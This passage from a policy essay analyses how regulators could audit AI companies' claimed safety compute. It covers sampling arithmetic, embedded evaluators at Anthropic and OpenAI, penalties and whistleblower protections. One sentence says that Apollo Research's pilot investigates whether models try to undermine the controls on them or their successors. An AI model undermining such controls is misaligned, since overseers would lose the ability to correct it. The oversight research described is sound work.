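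For each of 13 possibilities, Gan compares the probability of catastrophe under the regulator's rule with the probability under the fixed shares that would be best if the regulator knew that possibility was true. The gap is the loss from not knowing which possibility is true. The regulator picks the rule that makes the largest gap as small as possible. In the main case, this rule gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers.

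The largest gap, 5.9 percentage points, arises when safety research benefits from growing compute and also advances capability. The probability of catastrophe is then 36.2 percent instead of 30.3 percent. Knowing beforehand whether safety research advances capability would reduce the largest gap to zero, while knowing whether the research is weakly productive would leave it at 5.9 points.

The regulator in the model can let customers lose only a limited amount of service. When safety research also advances capability, better models arrive sooner and customers lose less, so an informed regulator could have chosen more safety research. Weak productivity doesn't change how much service customers lose to the research, so the regulator would still choose about as much as the limit allowed.

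These results depend on strong assumptions:

- A single company follows the rule and has no aims of its own. The regulator sees every allocation correctly.
- The shares stay constant over a period that lasts 18 months at full speed, and development without extra safety research carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.
- Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in that period, and no capability can arrive more than 12 months late.
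- Once the period ends, customers can use all the compute that capability research no longer needs.
- Safety compute either does nothing for capability or is one-fifth as effective as compute spent on capability research.
- The regulator learns which is true for free and without error.

The model covers only honest mixed work, so it can't show how valuable it is to catch relabelling, and the 5.9 points don't measure the benefit of an audit. Lifland and colleagues also use the one-fifth ratio when they assume that a 25 percent safety allocation advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent directly on capability research, but neither paper measured the ratio. Auditors could begin to measure it by testing a few large projects on the same starting model, so they should report how much each project advanced capability as well as whether its label was acceptable.

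### An audit with sixty draws

Auditors can check a company's account without examining every project by numbering each dollar that the company labelled as safety spending, drawing 60 at random, and examining the projects those dollars paid for. A $14 million project is then 14 times as likely to be drawn as a $1 million project, which matters because a few very large projects can account for most over-reporting, as they did in CARE's climate sample. The share of drawn dollars that fail the check is an estimate of the share of the money that the company over-reported.

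Suppose 18 of the 60 draws fail, or 30 percent. If p is the share that fails and n is the number of draws, the approximate 95 percent range is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/60) = 0.30 ± 0.116

The company over-reported by roughly 18 to 42 percent of what it claimed. The example company in the previous section claimed $140 million of safety-only research, or 7 percent of its research budget. This audit would lower the best estimate to $98 million, or 4.9 percent, with a range of 4.1 to 5.7 percent. If a law required companies to spend 5 percent of their research budgets on safety-only research, the auditors couldn't tell whether the company had complied. Even with 240 draws and the same failure rate, the range would be about 4.5 to 5.3 percent.

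Sixty draws are more useful when the company's figures are accurate, because if none fails, the auditors can be 95 percent confident that less than 5 percent of the money is mislabelled. When a company is close to the minimum, a regulator could credit it with only the bottom of the range, which is 4.1 percent in this example. That would give companies a reason to keep clear records and stay comfortably above the minimum.

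The formula accounts only for sampling error. Suppose two auditors independently judge every project in a sample of 60 draws. Both reject 12 of the draws, and only one of them rejects another 12. The failure rate is 20 percent if a rejection requires both auditors and 40 percent if one is enough. More draws wouldn't settle that disagreement, but agreeing on worked examples before the audit might.

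To check a compute floor, auditors would sample chip-hours instead of dollars. They should also sample some from capability research, to look for safety work that the company left out of its account. The effort looks manageable, since a team of six could finish in 40 working days if two auditors spent two days on each of 60 samples.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders already have much of the access this would require. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Its six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require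 METR to redact some sensitive findings.

Redaction could be a serious obstacle for a spending audit, because Anthropic names compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gives the team's first results, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

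Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It noted that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where marked. The two exercises covered different subjects, but closer access evidently doesn't guarantee that readers will see more of the evidence. This might be less of a problem for a spending audit, because its main result could be a single annual percentage with a range.

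Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic effectively. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. But in May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not support its own conclusion. This is decent evidence that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic, but that willingness doesn't help if Anthropic ends the arrangement.

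OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

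The published plans for these pilots concern how models behave, and neither includes a check on how much OpenAI spends on safety. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

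The table compares these arrangements with two other kinds of checker.

| Checker | Access | Publication and redaction | Is safety spending in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes; Anthropic can't veto but can require redactions | Not stated, but Anthropic has said it wants evaluators to monitor figures such as its safety share |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within agreed limits | Apollo publishes; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | No |
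| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks | Same terms as Apollo | No |
| Goodfire and METR at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Same terms as Apollo | Not among the stated aims |
| Financial auditors | Accounts, payroll and contracts | They publish an opinion on the accounts | Only the research total |
| Government examiners | Whatever a law grants | Whatever a law grants | Not yet |

The simplest way to add spending would be to have evaluators test the company's figure as a claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach for safety, with developers making claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. A suitable claim would be "At least 7 percent of our research spending went to safety-only work, broadly defined." The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September, doesn't require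 such a claim. As Gan notes, it provides for independent auditors but sets no amount of compute for safety research.

### Accountants and government examiners

Financial auditors could already check much of the published table. They know how to compare a research total with payroll, invoices and contracts, and they must follow strict rules on independence. But few could judge what an experiment was for, and the special audit in China's high-tech tax programme doesn't seem to have prevented relabelling. It would make more sense for accountants to verify the dollars and chip-hours while technical evaluators judged whether the work was labelled correctly.

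One firm could try to supply both skills. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, led by Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Until funding is settled, readers will reasonably wonder how freely a business partner can contradict the company it evaluates.

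Only a government can require a company to give outsiders access. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog warned that a company could cooperate while the findings did it little harm, then restrict access once an audit threatened to limit its training runs. Another reader gave the example of bank examiners, who have a legal right to enter banks and can arrive unannounced.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the obvious candidate for a similar role. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing some of the center's staff inside AI companies and raising its budget to at least $84 million a year, from up to $10 million in 2024. These staff would follow major research projects, internal use of models and attitudes to risk. The proposal doesn't include tracking safety spending, but the same staff could check it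 at little extra cost.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

An audit deters relabelling only if a company expects to lose more by relabelling than it gains. Suppose a company keeps $500 million of compute in capability research by calling it safety research. If auditors have a one in four chance of noticing, the fine must exceed $2 billion to deter the company. If likely reports from employees raise the chance to four in five, a fine above $625 million is enough. California's SB 53, by comparison, limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation.

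A regulator could require the company to make up twice the shortfall the following year, which avoids having to set a price for it. It should reserve heavier penalties for invented records and hidden jobs. If every disputed label brought a large fine, companies would stop describing mixed work candidly, and auditors would lose some of their best evidence.

Lifland and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how much compute serves customers if penalties were harsh enough, although they would still prefer auditors. Employees may be even more useful for checking safety compute, because researchers notice when chips don't arrive. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team knew about their compute shortage long before the public did.

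The law only partly protects employees who report problems with a company's account. SB 53 covers those who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law, as Fist and colleagues explain. An employee who reported a plainly false safety figure might qualify, because publishing one could break the law, but an employee who thought the company had counted too much mixed work as safety research probably wouldn't. A federal bill introduced in May 2025 would protect reports of security weaknesses, legal violations and dangers to the public, but it's also unclear whether it would cover disputes over classification.

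A compute floor could therefore include its own protection for anyone who reports a wrong label or a missing allocation. It could also require the head of each safety team to sign a quarterly statement of the chip-hours the team used. The protocol for the OpenAI pilots already provides for discussions with employees and some form of attestation. A company that wanted to invent a large amount of safety compute would then need several people to sign false statements.
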